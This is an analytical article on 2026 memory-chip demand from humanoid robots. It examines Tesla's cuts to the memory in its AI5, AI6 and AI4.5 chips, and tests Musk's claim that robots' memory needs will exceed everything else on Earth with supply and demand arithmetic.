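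Musk also said on the call that Tesla would have to solve memory, as well as processors and packaging, before it could scale up Optimus. His long-term answer is Terafab, a chipmaking venture linked to Tesla and SpaceX. Tesla has ordered equipment for a development factory in Austin that would make memory and processors. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Terafab aims to start volume production by the third quarter of 2028. Until then, Optimus production depends on the memory Tesla can buy.

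### October: AI5 and AI6

Musk announced the cuts on 1 October, the day after Micron's earnings call, in response to the X post about 10 billion robots. IT之家 reports that AI5 would have 72 GB of LPDDR5 instead of 144 GB, and AI6 would have 144 GB of LPDDR6 instead of 216 GB. According to 李, Musk called this the only way to get enough output for Optimus, and said it would also lower costs a lot.

李 notes that Musk had thanked Micron just over two months earlier, and offers two explanations. Optimus production may have been running ahead of expectations, so Tesla needed to secure parts early, or memory may have become the bottleneck. The second seems more likely, because Tesla has fallen far behind its robot targets.

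On 2 October Musk raised AI5 to 96 GB. cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) reports his explanation that Tesla would otherwise have been the only company using the lowest-density version of LPDDR5. Chipmakers sell LPDDR in packages of a few fixed sizes, and each processor connects to a fixed number of them. All three AI5 figures would fit a design with twelve packages of 12, 6 or 8 GB, though this layout is a guess. The sole buyer of an unusual part may have to pay more per gigabyte and can't turn to stock made for other customers. So 96 GB may have been easier to obtain than 72 GB, despite being a third more memory.

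Tesla could make these changes late because the memory is separate from the processor. cnBeta reports that Tesla finished the processor's design in April, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* notes that the chip uses industry-standard memory. Swapping in smaller packages doesn't change the connections, so the bandwidth stays the same.

### How many more chips this allows

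If Tesla's allocation is fixed, the number of chips it can equip is the allocation divided by the memory per chip. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that Tesla receives 14.4 million GB a year for AI5:

| Memory per AI5 chip | Chips Tesla can equip |
|---|---|
| 144 GB | 100,000 |
| 96 GB | 150,000 |
| 72 GB | 200,000 |

Cutting the memory in each chip by a third therefore makes any given allocation of memory enough for 50% more chips. The same holds for AI6, since 216 ÷ 144 is also 1.5. The extra chips will let Tesla build more robots only if memory is the scarcest part, and not if it is still short of working robot hands.

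Tesla would also save about $900 on each AI5 and $1,400 on each AI6 at the third quarter's average DRAM price of about $19 per gigabyte. At that price, 144 GB costs around $2,700 and 96 GB around $1,800. Tesla would save less if Micron's "reasonable terms" are well below the average price.

These quantities are small for the memory industry. A full year's output from the Fremont line, a million robots with one 96 GB chip each, would need 0.096 exabytes, or about 0.24% of this year's world DRAM output. Tesla had to economise even though it needed so little, which suggests that other buyers had already claimed most of the supply, rather than that robots are a large source of demand.

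### November: the car chip AI4.5

Tesla's cars now use a chip called AI4. In April, Musk described an upgrade that would double each chip's memory from 16 to 32 GB and raise computing power and bandwidth by about 10%, with production starting in mid-2027 (刘, 2026, *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*). Tesla later called the upgrade AI4.5. Each car has two chips, so its total memory would have been 64 GB (Ro, 2026, *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*).

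On 22 November Musk wrote that Tesla had cut AI4.5 to 24 GB per chip because "RAM is super expensive". He added that it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints". The same day he wrote that AI4 "costs twice as much now due to memory and storage price hikes", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026).

A doubling is plausible if memory and storage already made up a fair part of the cost. Suppose the computer used to cost $300, including $100 for memory and storage, and the price of those parts then rose fourfold while everything else stayed the same. The total would be $600, two-thirds of it for memory and storage. The dollar amounts are invented, but a fourfold rise is roughly in line with the growth in DRAM revenue since late 2025.

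Ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had decided to abandon AI4.5, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tesla has not confirmed the decision. According to Faisal's summary, Tesla had moved the chip to LPDDR5X to save energy, and the new memory couldn't deliver data fast enough. AI4 uses GDDR, a fast type of DRAM made for graphics cards, according to *特斯拉砍掉AI4.5项目，对内存芯片厂商是利好还是利空？* (出行白皮书, 2026).

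Dropping AI4.5 would leave more LPDDR for robots, although the reported reason for dropping it was bandwidth. Putting two 24 GB chips in each of the roughly 1.7 million vehicles Tesla builds in a year would have used 82 million GB, enough for 850,000 AI5 chips. Cars that stay on AI4 use a different kind of memory from Optimus, though the same companies make both kinds.

This relief may not last. Faisal reports that Tesla is considering simpler, lower-power versions of AI5 and AI6 for cars, because the current designs use enough electricity to shorten driving range. Putting two 96 GB chips in each of 1.7 million cars a year would take 0.33 exabytes of memory, more than three times as much as putting one in each of a million robots. In Musk's comparison, the cars' memory would count as part of everything else.

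### Whether less memory makes Optimus worse

Musk expects the October cuts to have a negligible effect on Optimus, because bandwidth is more likely than capacity to limit its performance. His reasoning holds as long as the robot's models fit in the smaller memory, since unused memory doesn't make a model run faster. Nvidia made a similar choice with the T3000, its 32 GB version of Jetson Thor.

The demanding robot estimated earlier needs about 76 GB, which would fit in 96 GB but not in 72 GB. Musk attributed the increase on 2 October to which parts were available, but the change may also have made his claim about performance much safer.

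Tesla's own figures for AI5 give some further support. The original design had nine times AI4's memory capacity but only five times its bandwidth, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk reveals new information on Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving*. Dividing the first number by the second shows how long a chip takes to read its whole memory once, compared with AI4:

| Chip | Capacity (AI4 = 1) | Bandwidth (AI4 = 1) | Time to read all memory (AI4 = 1) |
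|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 with 144 GB | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| AI5 with 96 GB | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| AI5 with 72 GB | 4.5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| AI4.5 with 32 GB, as planned in April | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

If bandwidth set the speed, a model that filled the original AI5's memory would have run only a little over half as often as one that filled AI4's. With 96 GB, AI5's ratio of capacity to bandwidth is close to AI4's. So a single fast model would have struggled to use most of the memory Tesla removed.

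Musk's argument fails when the models no longer fit in memory. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 100 GB. If it uses 5 billion of them for each token, the processor reads only about 5 GB per token, so the model needs little bandwidth for its size. It would have fitted in the original AI5 with 44 GB to spare, but it can't fit in 96 GB without further compression.

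Running several models at once can cause the same problem. If they don't all fit in memory, the robot must load some from flash when it needs them. Fast flash can read roughly 5 GB per second, so a 10 GB model takes two seconds to load. A robot can wait that long to decide which room to clean next, but not to react when it is carrying a pan of hot water and meets a child in the doorway.

Tesla's earlier plans also suggest that capacity matters. The April design for AI4.5 doubled the memory but barely raised the bandwidth, which would have made little sense if Tesla had no use for more capacity. Electrek (2026) took the design as a sign that Tesla's engineers considered AI4's memory tight. In January, Electrek (2026) had reported that the newer self-driving models needed more memory and computing power than earlier ones. That article was about a different car computer, also labelled AI4.5,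 which Tesla was already shipping.

A company might reasonably want more memory than today's models need, because the models can grow for years after a customer has bought the machine. Tesla has already had this problem with bandwidth. Musk said in April that cars with the older AI3 chip could not drive without supervision because it has only an eighth of AI4's bandwidth. When memory was cheap, a company could add extra gigabytes at little cost in case the models outgrew the chip. At 2026 prices, Tesla has evidently decided to take more of that risk.

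The reported end of AI4.5 is evidence that bandwidth can decide whether a chip succeeds, but not that capacity is unimportant. Direct evidence about capacity would have to come from Optimus itself. When Musk announced the October cuts, 李 found no technical data or test results behind his claim, and Tesla doesn't seem to have published any since. 出行白皮书 reports that Samsung began trial production of AI5 in Texas in September, and that mass production is planned for 2027, with AI6 following in 2028. Musk is probably right that 96 GB is enough for the robot AI models known today, but a robot sold in 2027 may have to run much larger models before it wears out.

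### One chip or two

Musk's figures are per chip, so the memory in a robot also depends on how many chips it has. cnBeta mentions both one-chip and two-chip versions of AI5, without saying which Optimus will use. 박 treats AI6's 144 GB as the memory of a whole robot, which implies one chip. Tesla's cars have two chips, and Optimus might too.

| | One chip | Two chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI5, original plan | 144 GB | 288 GB |
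| AI5, latest | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| AI6, original plan | 216 GB | 432 GB |
| AI6, latest | 144 GB | 288 GB |

An Optimus would have about half the 200 GB that Micron expects in a humanoid if it used one AI5, and close to the full amount if it used two. Under Tesla's original plan, a robot with one AI6 would also have matched Micron's estimate. Micron may well have had Tesla's plans in mind, since it had already reserved memory for the company. If so, Tesla's cuts made the estimate out of date a day after Micron gave it.

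If a million Optimus robots with one 96 GB chip each were added to Counterpoint's forecast for 2030, the average humanoid would have 76 GB of memory, compared with the 143 GB calculated earlier for Optimus robots with 200 GB. This would lower the forecast of humanoids' total memory demand by almost half.

Tesla's decisions support part of Musk's claim about robots and memory. Optimus is already competing with phones and servers for LPDDR, before Tesla has sold any of the robots to outside customers, and Tesla is giving it priority over new cars for its best chips. But scarcity also reduces the memory in each robot, which is one of the two factors in the demand formula. With a fixed allocation of memory, Tesla can equip 50% more robots, but their total memory use stays the same.

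Tesla could reverse the cuts once memory becomes cheaper. TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028, the year Tesla plans to mass-produce AI6. Tesla may also be able to fit larger memory packages without a new processor.

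## 26 October 2026: Musk's prediction and the numbers it would take

When an X account posted Counterpoint's forecast on 26 October, Musk called the analysis absurd and replied that robots' memory needs "will exceed everything else on Earth", in IBTimes UK's wording. He gave no date, number of robots or amount of memory per robot.

If all other uses of memory stayed at their 2026 level of about 40 exabytes a year, Musk's claim would require factories to build at least 200 million robots a year with 200 GB each. They will probably build about 60,000 humanoids in 2026.

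### Musk's argument

According to 董, Musk starts from the idea that AI has to run in physical machines to move or change physical objects. Molla, a reporter for Sherwood News, says Musk made a similar point in March, when he wrote that Tesla would probably be the first company to put artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people) into a "humanoid/atom-shaping form".

This is true, but it doesn't show how much memory is needed. An excavator moves a great deal of matter with very little memory. A humanoid needs much more because it has to see, plan, and keep working when the network fails. Even so, the motor control that has to stay on board may fit in less than a gigabyte, with the larger models on a nearby server.

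A better version of the argument is that each robot running its model on board needs its own copy, whereas users of a data centre can share one. A billion such robots would need a billion copies. If AI takes over most physical work, the copies could take up an enormous amount of memory in total, even if each is fairly small. The total depends on the number of robots, which Musk didn't give in his reply.

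Musk added that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would need far more computing than robots would. But he expects nearly all of that computing to run in space, and called it "deep space compute".

### How space removes the largest rival

Without this second step, Musk's argument would be inconsistent. AI chips need memory to work, so if superintelligence needs far more computing than robots, it will almost certainly need more memory too. Robots could then be the largest users of memory on Earth only if superintelligence ran elsewhere. 快科技 draws the same conclusion from his remarks.

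Servers get about 15 of the 40 exabytes of DRAM made this year. If all servers were moved off Earth today, that would leave 25 exabytes for phones, PCs, cars and everything else. Matching that would take 125 million robots with 200 GB each.

The effect is much larger after ten years, because servers are the fastest-growing use. Suppose that total demand without robots grows 20% a year if data centres stay on Earth. If they leave, suppose that the remaining uses grow 5% a year. Both rates are assumptions:

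| | Other uses after ten years | Robots a year needed to match them, at 200 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres stay on Earth | 248 exabytes | 1.24 billion |
| All data centres move to space | 41 exabytes | about 200 million |

Moving the data centres off Earth would therefore make the claim about six times easier to fulfil, but nearly all of them would have to move. If superintelligence used fifty times as much memory as robots and 2% of that memory stayed on Earth, that 2% would equal the robots' total.

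Some computing would probably stay on or near Earth because of delay. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon from Earth, so a request to a server near the Moon would take at least 2.6 seconds to answer. That delay is acceptable for designing a new drug but too long for running a video game or driving a car. Satellites in low orbit would respond much faster, though most people wouldn't call low orbit deep space.

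The memory used in space would presumably also have to be made in factories on Earth. Musk's chipmaking venture Terafab aims to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. In May, TechInsights described the memory side of this plan as "wide open" and set out to estimate how much DRAM, HBM and flash the plan would require.

An Nvidia Vera Rubin rack with the reduced LPDDR configuration holds about 25 TB of LPDDR and 20 TB of HBM. If each rack uses 200 kilowatts, a terawatt would power 5 million racks, which would contain roughly 225 exabytes of memory. That is more than five times this year's world output. It is also slightly more than the 200 exabytes a year needed to keep 10 billion robots in service, if each has 200 GB and lasts ten years.

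Musk's claim is therefore only about memory used on Earth. It could be true even if robots were only the second-largest market for memory chips, behind uses in orbit, though a chipmaker earns the same from a chip in either place.

### What evidence there is for computing in space

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Musk as expecting that within five years, companies will launch more AI into space each year than the total then running on Earth. He put the amount at a few hundred gigawatts a year or more, and thought 20 to 30 Starship rockets would be enough. StationLM's *Cheeky Pint*, a page of quotations from Musk's interview on the podcast of that name, includes his prediction that space will be the better place for AI within 36 months.

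The case for putting data centres in space is mostly about electricity. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds in the way, and they don't take up land. "You can't scale very much on Earth," Musk said on *Cheeky Pint*. He expects power to limit AI until the data centres are in space, and chips to limit it after that.

The engineering would be very difficult. 东方财富网 lists launch costs, heat, maintenance, communication delays and the lack of infrastructure in orbit as obstacles. With no air to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. At 60°C, a panel radiates roughly 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A gigawatt of computing would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of panels, and adding 300 gigawatts a year would require about 240 square kilometres of new panels each year.

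The number of launches would be just as extreme. If satellites could run 100 watts of computing per kilogram, 300 gigawatts would require 3 million tonnes of satellites. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching them would take 30,000 flights a year. With 30 rockets, each would have to fly nearly three times a day. Satellites would have to be many times lighter to make this look routine.

Musk's longer-term plans depend on technology that nobody has built. Gizmodo's *‘We’ll Find the Remnants of Ancient Alien Civilizations’* reports that he told staff at his AI company xAI that he wanted to see a mass driver on the Moon shooting AI satellites into deep space. A mass driver is a long electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without a rocket. *Elon's Space Data Centers Don't Add Up. Space Power Does* (Bronsdon, 2026), a podcast episode with Richard Campbell, is more favourable to generating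 power in space than to putting data centres there.

Companies' spending is better evidence than their forecasts. TrendForce expects the largest cloud companies to invest 50% more in 2027 than in 2026, and presumably almost all of that will go into data centres on the ground. There is little reason so far to think that nearly all advanced AI will run in space, though computing there may well grow and some of it could be useful within a few years. A fair test of Musk's claim should therefore count data centres as part of everything else on Earth.

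### Robots needed each year

In any year, robots overtake everything else when:

**robots built in the year = DRAM used by everything else ÷ DRAM per robot**

Humanoids use only about 0.001 exabytes in 2026, so practically all of the 40 exabytes goes to other uses. The table shows how many robots would match those uses today, and how many it would take after ten years of growth:

| DRAM per robot | No growth (40 exabytes) | Ten years at 10% a year (104 exabytes) | Ten years at 20% a year (248 exabytes) |
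|---|---|---|---|
| 39 GB (Counterpoint's average for 2030) | 1.03 billion | 2.66 billion | 6.35 billion |
| 96 GB (one AI5 chip, after Musk raised it from 72 GB on 2 October) | 417 million | 1.08 billion | 2.58 billion |
| 144 GB (one AI6 chip) | 278 million | 720 million | 1.72 billion |
| 200 GB (Micron's comparison with cars) | 200 million | 519 million | 1.24 billion |

With the figure of 45 exabytes that circulated on X, all of these numbers would be an eighth higher.

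The lowest number in the table, 200 million robots a year, is more than twice the number of cars and trucks the world builds annually. If each robot lasted ten years, 2 billion would be in service, or about one for every four people. With 39 GB of memory per robot, factories would have to build about as many humanoids a year as the number of smartphones now sold.

World DRAM output would also have to at least double, because the robots' memory would come on top of everyone else's. Chipmakers would need to make 80 exabytes a year if other uses didn't grow, and almost 500 if those uses grew 20% a year for ten years.

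### How close the forecasts come

None of the main forecasts for the next ten years gets near these numbers:

| Scenario | Robots a year | DRAM per robot | Total DRAM | Share of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint's forecast for 2030 | 551,000 | 39 GB | 0.02 exabytes | 0.05% |
| Tesla's Fremont line at 20,000 a week, with one 96 GB AI5 chip per robot | 1.04 million | 96 GB | 0.1 exabytes | 0.25% |
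| Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035, at Micron's 200 GB | 6.5 million | 200 GB | 1.3 exabytes | 3% |
| Morgan Stanley's billion robots in use in 2050, if each lasts ten years | 100 million | 200 GB | 20 exabytes | 50% |

Even with the higher estimate of memory per robot, Goldman's forecast falls short by a factor of about 31. The 2050 scenario reaches half of today's output and would match it only if each robot had 400 GB of memory.

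Comparing future robots with today's memory output also overstates their relative demand. If other uses grew 10% a year, they would need 94 exabytes in 2035, and the robots Goldman forecasts would need only 1.4% as much. At 20% a year, the figure would be 0.6%.

Robots could catch up later because their production starts so small that it can grow much faster than the memory market. Goldman expects shipments to grow about 49% a year from 2030 to 2035. If that rate continued and each robot had 200 GB, robots would match today's 40 exabytes in about 2044.

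If other uses grew 20% a year, robots would not overtake them until about 2058. By then factories would be building about 73 billion humanoids a year, several for every person on Earth. Neither growth rate could last that long, but the calculation shows that robots would have to overtake a fast-growing data-centre market early, unless the memory in each robot also kept growing.

### Memory in use

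The day after Musk's post, 东方财富网 paraphrased the claim differently, reporting that he said robots' memory would exceed that of all other devices on Earth combined. This sounds more like a comparison of installed stock than of annual demand.

Musk had already replied to a similar calculation on 1 October, in the X post that IT之家 described. That calculation put the total memory of 10 billion robots at 2,000 exabytes, or about 50 years of world DRAM output at the 2026 level.

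A fair comparison for the robots' 2,000 exabytes is the memory inside everything else. Nobody seems to publish this total, but a rough estimate is possible. If phones, PCs and servers last five years on average, and DRAM output has been growing 20% a year, the memory made over the past five years comes to 40 + 33 + 28 + 23 + 19, or about 140 exabytes. The robots would have about fourteen times as much.

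The number of robots needed to match today's stock is much smaller than 10 billion:

| DRAM per robot | Robots in use needed to match 140 exabytes |
|---|---|
| 39 GB | 3.6 billion |
| 96 GB | 1.5 billion |
| 144 GB | 970 million |
| 200 GB | 700 million |

This test is easier for Musk's prediction to pass than the one based on annual demand, mainly because the robots stay in use twice as long as the other machines. If robots last ten years, keeping 700 million in service takes 70 million new ones a year, about a third of the 200 million required by the other test. So there could be a period when robots hold more memory than everything else on Earth while phone makers and data centres still buy more each year than robot makers do.

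Even if world memory output grew 20% a year and robots took half of it from 2027 on, they would not reach 2,000 exabytes until 2042, ignoring any that wore out. By then factories would be making about 740 exabytes a year, more than eighteen times as much as now. Everything else would have received the other half, so robots would hold more memory than other machines only because they lasted longer.

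Musk said "needs", which could mean either. Annual demand is the better test for anyone interested in the memory market, because it determines how much chipmakers sell.

### The best case for Musk

Musk has long argued that there will be more robots than people. At Tesla's 2023 shareholder meeting, he estimated demand for a robot like Optimus at 10 billion units, or perhaps 20 billion if there were two for every person, according to CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on Optimus robot*. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the idea at Davos in January 2026 and described robots looking after children and elderly parents.

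If a humanoid could do most physical work for the price of a small car, these numbers would not be absurd. Many households own more than one car, and a robot that cooked, cleaned and cared for a sick relative might be worth more to them than a car. Companies would want robots too. Keeping 10 billion robots in service would take the 200 exabytes of memory a year calculated earlier, five times what everything else uses now.

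Production could also grow faster than it does in ordinary industries, because robots could help to build robots. Musk calls Optimus an "infinite money glitch" for this reason. Suppose that Tesla and its competitors make 1 million humanoids with 200 GB each in 2028 and double the number every year after that. The year in which robots overtake everything else depends on how fast the other uses grow:

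| Growth of other uses | Robots overtake in | Robots built that year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2036 | 256 million |
| 10% a year | 2038 | 1.02 billion |
| 20% a year | 2040 | 4.1 billion |

In the last case, factories would have built a total of about 8 billion robots by 2040, or roughly one for every person. That would be extraordinarily fast growth for a large machine. But if production did keep doubling, even rapid growth in data centres would delay the crossing by only four years.

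Memory per robot may rise as well. Counterpoint forecasts that it will grow 20% a year until 2030. If that continued, and other uses also grew 20% a year, the number of robots needed would stay at 2.1 billion a year, which is today's 40 exabytes divided by today's average of 19 GB per robot. If memory per robot grew faster than that, because robots began to run mixture-of-experts models or several large models at once, the number needed would fall every year.

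The chipmakers can probably expand production enough, given time. Under their current plans, the four largest could make up to 96 exabytes in 2030. If other uses stayed at 40 exabytes, the remaining 56 would be enough for 280 million robots with 200 GB each. 권 reports that robots may eventually also use 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically to fit more on a chip.

Other uses of memory may grow more slowly than the chipmakers hope. 金融界's *用于人形机器人的DRAM市场规模预计五年内扩张约20倍* (2026) cites recent Wall Street reports forecasting that AI's demand for memory will peak in the fourth quarter of 2027, after which humanoids could become the main source of new demand. The prediction about humanoids is hard to believe for this decade, because Counterpoint's forecast implies that they will add about 0.01 exabytes of demand between 2029 and 2030, whereas 1% growth in today's other uses would add 0.4 exabytes.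 A long slump in data-centre spending would still bring Musk's target closer.

Musk's prediction would also be easier to meet if self-driving cars counted. He wrote "robots", and a self-driving car is arguably one. If all of the roughly 90 million cars and trucks built each year had 200 GB of memory, they would need 18 exabytes. Cars use about 1.4 exabytes now, so everything other than cars and humanoids would use 38.6. To match that, humanoids would need only another 20.6 exabytes, enough for about 103 million of them a year, half as many as before. But Musk was replying to a forecast about humanoids, so this seems a generous reading.

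### The best case against

Data centres are growing from a much larger base. If memory use outside robots grows 20% a year, it will pass 200 exabytes in 2035. For robots to use more, the world would have to be building a billion of them a year, with 200 GB each, by about then. At 10% growth, it would have until 2043. Musk's prediction therefore requires robot production to reach a very large scale before data centres have grown too far, unless the data centres move into space.

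There is little sign of such speed yet. In January, according to Fortune, Musk wrote that early production is "always very slow" and speeds up more slowly the more new parts and steps a product has. Almost everything about Optimus is new. He also predicted at Davos that functional humanoids would exist by the end of 2026. Some humanoids do useful work, but the few Optimus robots in Tesla's factories were still doing specific programmed tasks in August.

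More robots would also require more servers to train and support them, and the memory in those servers counts toward "everything else" in Musk's comparison. A robot that does most of its computing on a server might need only 8 GB on board, and it would take 5 billion such robots a year to match today's demand for memory from all other uses. In that case, robots could transform the economy without ever needing more memory than everything else.

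Memory supply is also a problem, at least for the next few years. According to 东方财富网, SK Hynix attributes the long shortage to manufacturing becoming more difficult and the time it takes to build factories. Robot makers would need as much memory as all other buyers combined, which would cost about $760 billion a year at the third quarter's average price. That demand would raise prices unless supply had grown first. Higher prices would give robot makers a strong reason to use less memory in each machine, as Tesla did in October with far smaller quantities.

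Better software could have the same effect even when memory is cheap. Compression can cut a model's size to a quarter, and a robot maker that sells millions of machines saves money on every gigabyte it leaves out. Data centre operators can compress models too, but they often use the freed memory to serve more customers or work on longer tasks. A household robot controls only one body, so it may have less use for spare memory.

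### The number of robots decides the result

The assumptions differ greatly in how much they can change the answer:

| Assumption | Low value | High value | High as a multiple of low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM per robot | 39 GB | 200 GB | 5 |
| Other uses after ten years | 40 exabytes | 248 exabytes | 6 |
| Robots built in a year | 551,000 | 1 billion | 1,800 |

The low number of robots is derived from Counterpoint's forecast for 2030, and the high one is the number needed to keep Musk's 10 billion in service. The very different dates explain part of the gap, but no plausible change in memory per robot could make up for it. At the 6.5 million robots Goldman expects in 2035, each would need more than 6,000 GB of DRAM, about thirty times Micron's estimate, for robots to use as much as everything else does today. Even at the 10 million a year that one strategist assumed after Musk's post, each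 would need 4,000 GB.

At a billion robots a year, however, 40 GB each would be enough, which is almost exactly the average Counterpoint expects in 2030. Musk's prediction could therefore be right even with Counterpoint's figure for memory per robot, if he is right about the number of robots and other uses of memory stay near their present level.

If other uses instead grow 20% a year for ten years, those billion robots would need 248 GB each, which is above Micron's figure but still possible. So the growth of data centres on Earth, and any move to space, could decide the outcome only if factories were already building hundreds of millions of robots.

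## After the post: which chipmakers could gain

After Musk's post, Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at the investment research firm Futurum Equities, estimated how much memory Tesla's Optimus robots could require. According to 快科技, he calculated that if Tesla reaches its goal of 10 million robots a year and puts 72 GB of memory in each, it would need 720 petabytes a year. He added that robots use LPDDR rather than HBM, so Micron and SK Hynix could gain a much larger market as AI moves into physical machines.

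At current prices this memory would cost about $14 billion a year, less than 2% of what DRAM makers now earn. IBTimes UK describes the scenario as hypothetical and its scale as uncertain.

### Boloor's scenario in dollars

Boloor's 72 GB figure was out of date, since Musk had raised AI5's memory to 96 GB on 2 October. At 96 GB each, 10 million robots would need 960 petabytes. The total could be higher, because Tesla's target of 10 million a year is for Optimus 4, and a factory of that size would probably use AI6 or a later chip by the time it reached full output. Tesla plans to mass-produce AI6, which has 144 GB, in 2028.

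Large customers negotiate LPDDR prices privately, but the average price of all DRAM is a rough guide to them. That average was about $19 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's figures imply that DRAM makers took in about $41 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, just before contract prices rose steeply. If they sold about 9 exabytes, the average was a little under $5 per gigabyte. LPDDR probably sold for less, because the average includes more expensive HBM.

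| Memory per robot | Total for 10 million robots | Share of 2026 world output | Value at $19 per GB | Value at $5 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GB | 0.72 exabytes | 1.8% | $13.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 96 GB | 0.96 exabytes | 2.4% | $18.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 144 GB | 1.44 exabytes | 3.6% | $27.4 billion | $7.2 billion |

The shares assume world output of 40 exabytes. With the 45 exabytes that 快科技 uses, the first two would be 1.6% and 2.1%.

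Counterpoint expects the whole memory market, including flash, to be worth $1.52 trillion in 2027. The $18.2 billion would be 1.2% of that. At the price before the shortage, the $18.2 billion would have been $4.8 billion, or 2% of the 2025 market.

According to 东方财富网, an X user had already made a similar calculation. If 550,000 robots need 21.5 petabytes, twenty times as many would need only 430 petabytes, compared with world DRAM output of about 48 exabytes in 2026. 东方财富网 reports that Musk called this post absurd, whereas 董 says Musk was replying to @wallstengine's summary of the forecast. Boloor's total is only about 1.7 times the X user's, or 2.2 times with 96 GB per robot. Boloor's scenario would benefit chipmakers, but it gives little support to Musk's claim.

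快科技 goes much further than Boloor, concluding that 10 million robots a year would disrupt the memory market far more than AI data centres do now. That is almost certainly wrong, because servers are getting about 15 exabytes of DRAM this year, roughly sixteen times what the robots would need with 96 GB each.

The effect on LPDDR alone would be larger. Citrini and Hana estimate that Apple and Samsung are likely to use 5.7 exabytes of it in 2027, and Nvidia may get about 3.6. The robots' 0.96 exabytes would be about a tenth of those three companies' combined use, and a smaller share of all LPDDR. Even Nvidia can't buy all the LPDDR it wants, so the added demand would matter.

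### LPDDR or server memory

News reports differ on who said that robots use LPDDR. 快科技 attributes the remark to Boloor, and 东方财富网 to Musk. The remark seems to be Boloor's, because the posts by Musk that 董 quotes don't mention any type of memory, and 东方财富网's version closely matches Boloor's wording about a larger market outside data centres.

董 also cites a Yahoo Finance report that humanoids will use server-grade DRAM, and that Micron can supply them without developing new products. But Jetson Thor and Tesla's next robot chips all use LPDDR, which suggests otherwise. A week before Musk's post, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI* that Micron was developing a memory architecture for humanoids, which have to process sensor data on limited battery power.

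The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because "server memory" now includes LPDDR. A chipmaker that produces LPDDR5X for Nvidia's Vera processors could sell similar chips to robot makers. But there is little evidence that humanoids will use HBM.

Robots' use of LPDDR also affects how much chipmakers would earn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What CEO Sanjay Mehrota Just Said* (2026), published in May, puts the price of HBM per bit at up to several times that of ordinary DRAM. On that basis, a gigabyte sold to a robot maker would bring in much less than one sold for an AI chip. But the price gap that TechInsights tracked had nearly closed by the second quarter, which makes LPDDR the better business because it takes fewer wafers per gigabyte.

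### Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung

Micron has the clearest link to Optimus, as it is the company Musk thanked for memory. *Tesla names TSMC, Samsung, Micron as key partners for Optimus robot scale-up* (Chen, 2026) reports that Musk called all three companies critical partners on Tesla's July earnings call. According to TrendForce, he said that Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures processors designed by others, were investing heavily to expand capacity for Optimus and Tesla's self-driving vehicles. He appears to have meant their processor factories in Texas and Arizona.

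SK Hynix isn't among the partners Chen lists. It may still sell memory to Tesla, and 10 million robots a year would probably need more than one supplier. But Boloor's scenario includes only Optimus robots, so it is a better argument for Micron than for SK Hynix.

Being a named partner doesn't guarantee large sales, though. TrendForce reports that in July Musk said Tesla had secured enough memory. Ten weeks later he cut the memory in both robot chips because Tesla couldn't get enough.

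SK Hynix is closer to Nvidia. On 8 June the two companies announced a long-term plan to develop memory together, according to 권. The plan covers Jetson Thor, Vera Rubin servers, Vera processors and RTX Spark, Nvidia's platform for AI PCs. Many robot makers buy Nvidia's computers, so SK Hynix could gain without guessing which robot makers will succeed.

How much SK Hynix gains depends on which computers robot makers buy. A million Jetson Thor computers with 128 GB each would need about $2.4 billion worth of memory at $19 per gigabyte. A million of the cheaper T3000, with 32 GB each, would need only $0.6 billion worth. Developing memory with Nvidia doesn't guarantee that SK Hynix will be the only supplier, and robots are a small part of a plan that includes Nvidia's servers.

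Samsung has the widest range of robot products. On its earnings call on 30 July, it said it was developing a set of robot chips that combines low-power memory, image sensors and processors made in its own factories. It could earn money from several parts of a robot. Samsung also set up an office in July to develop and sell its own humanoids, which would give its chip business a customer inside the company.

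The Korea Daily reports that Samsung is also adapting a removable solid-state drive, originally designed for cars, and wants to make such drives standard in robots within five years. A removable drive would let an owner replace worn-out flash or add space without changing the whole computer. Sales of these drives wouldn't count towards Musk's claim, which is about RAM, but they could matter to Samsung. If 10 million robots were built each year with 2 terabytes of flash each, they would need 20 exabytes a year.

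Samsung also exhibited LPDDR5X-PIM at a chip fair in Seoul, as a photograph in 박's article shows. This low-power memory can do some calculations itself, so less data would have to travel between memory and processor. That could help robots, because memory bandwidth limits many of today's models. But processor designers and software developers would have to support LPDDR5X-PIM, so it is less certain to sell than ordinary LPDDR.

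Boloor's argument about LPDDR doesn't explain why Micron and SK Hynix would gain more than Samsung. 快科技 notes that all three have mature LPDDR production, whereas SK Hynix dominates HBM, followed by Samsung. A shift towards LPDDR would, if anything, reduce SK Hynix's advantage. Boloor may have chosen Micron and SK Hynix because they sell mostly memory. Samsung also sells phones and televisions, so an order of the same size would change its total profit by a smaller percentage.

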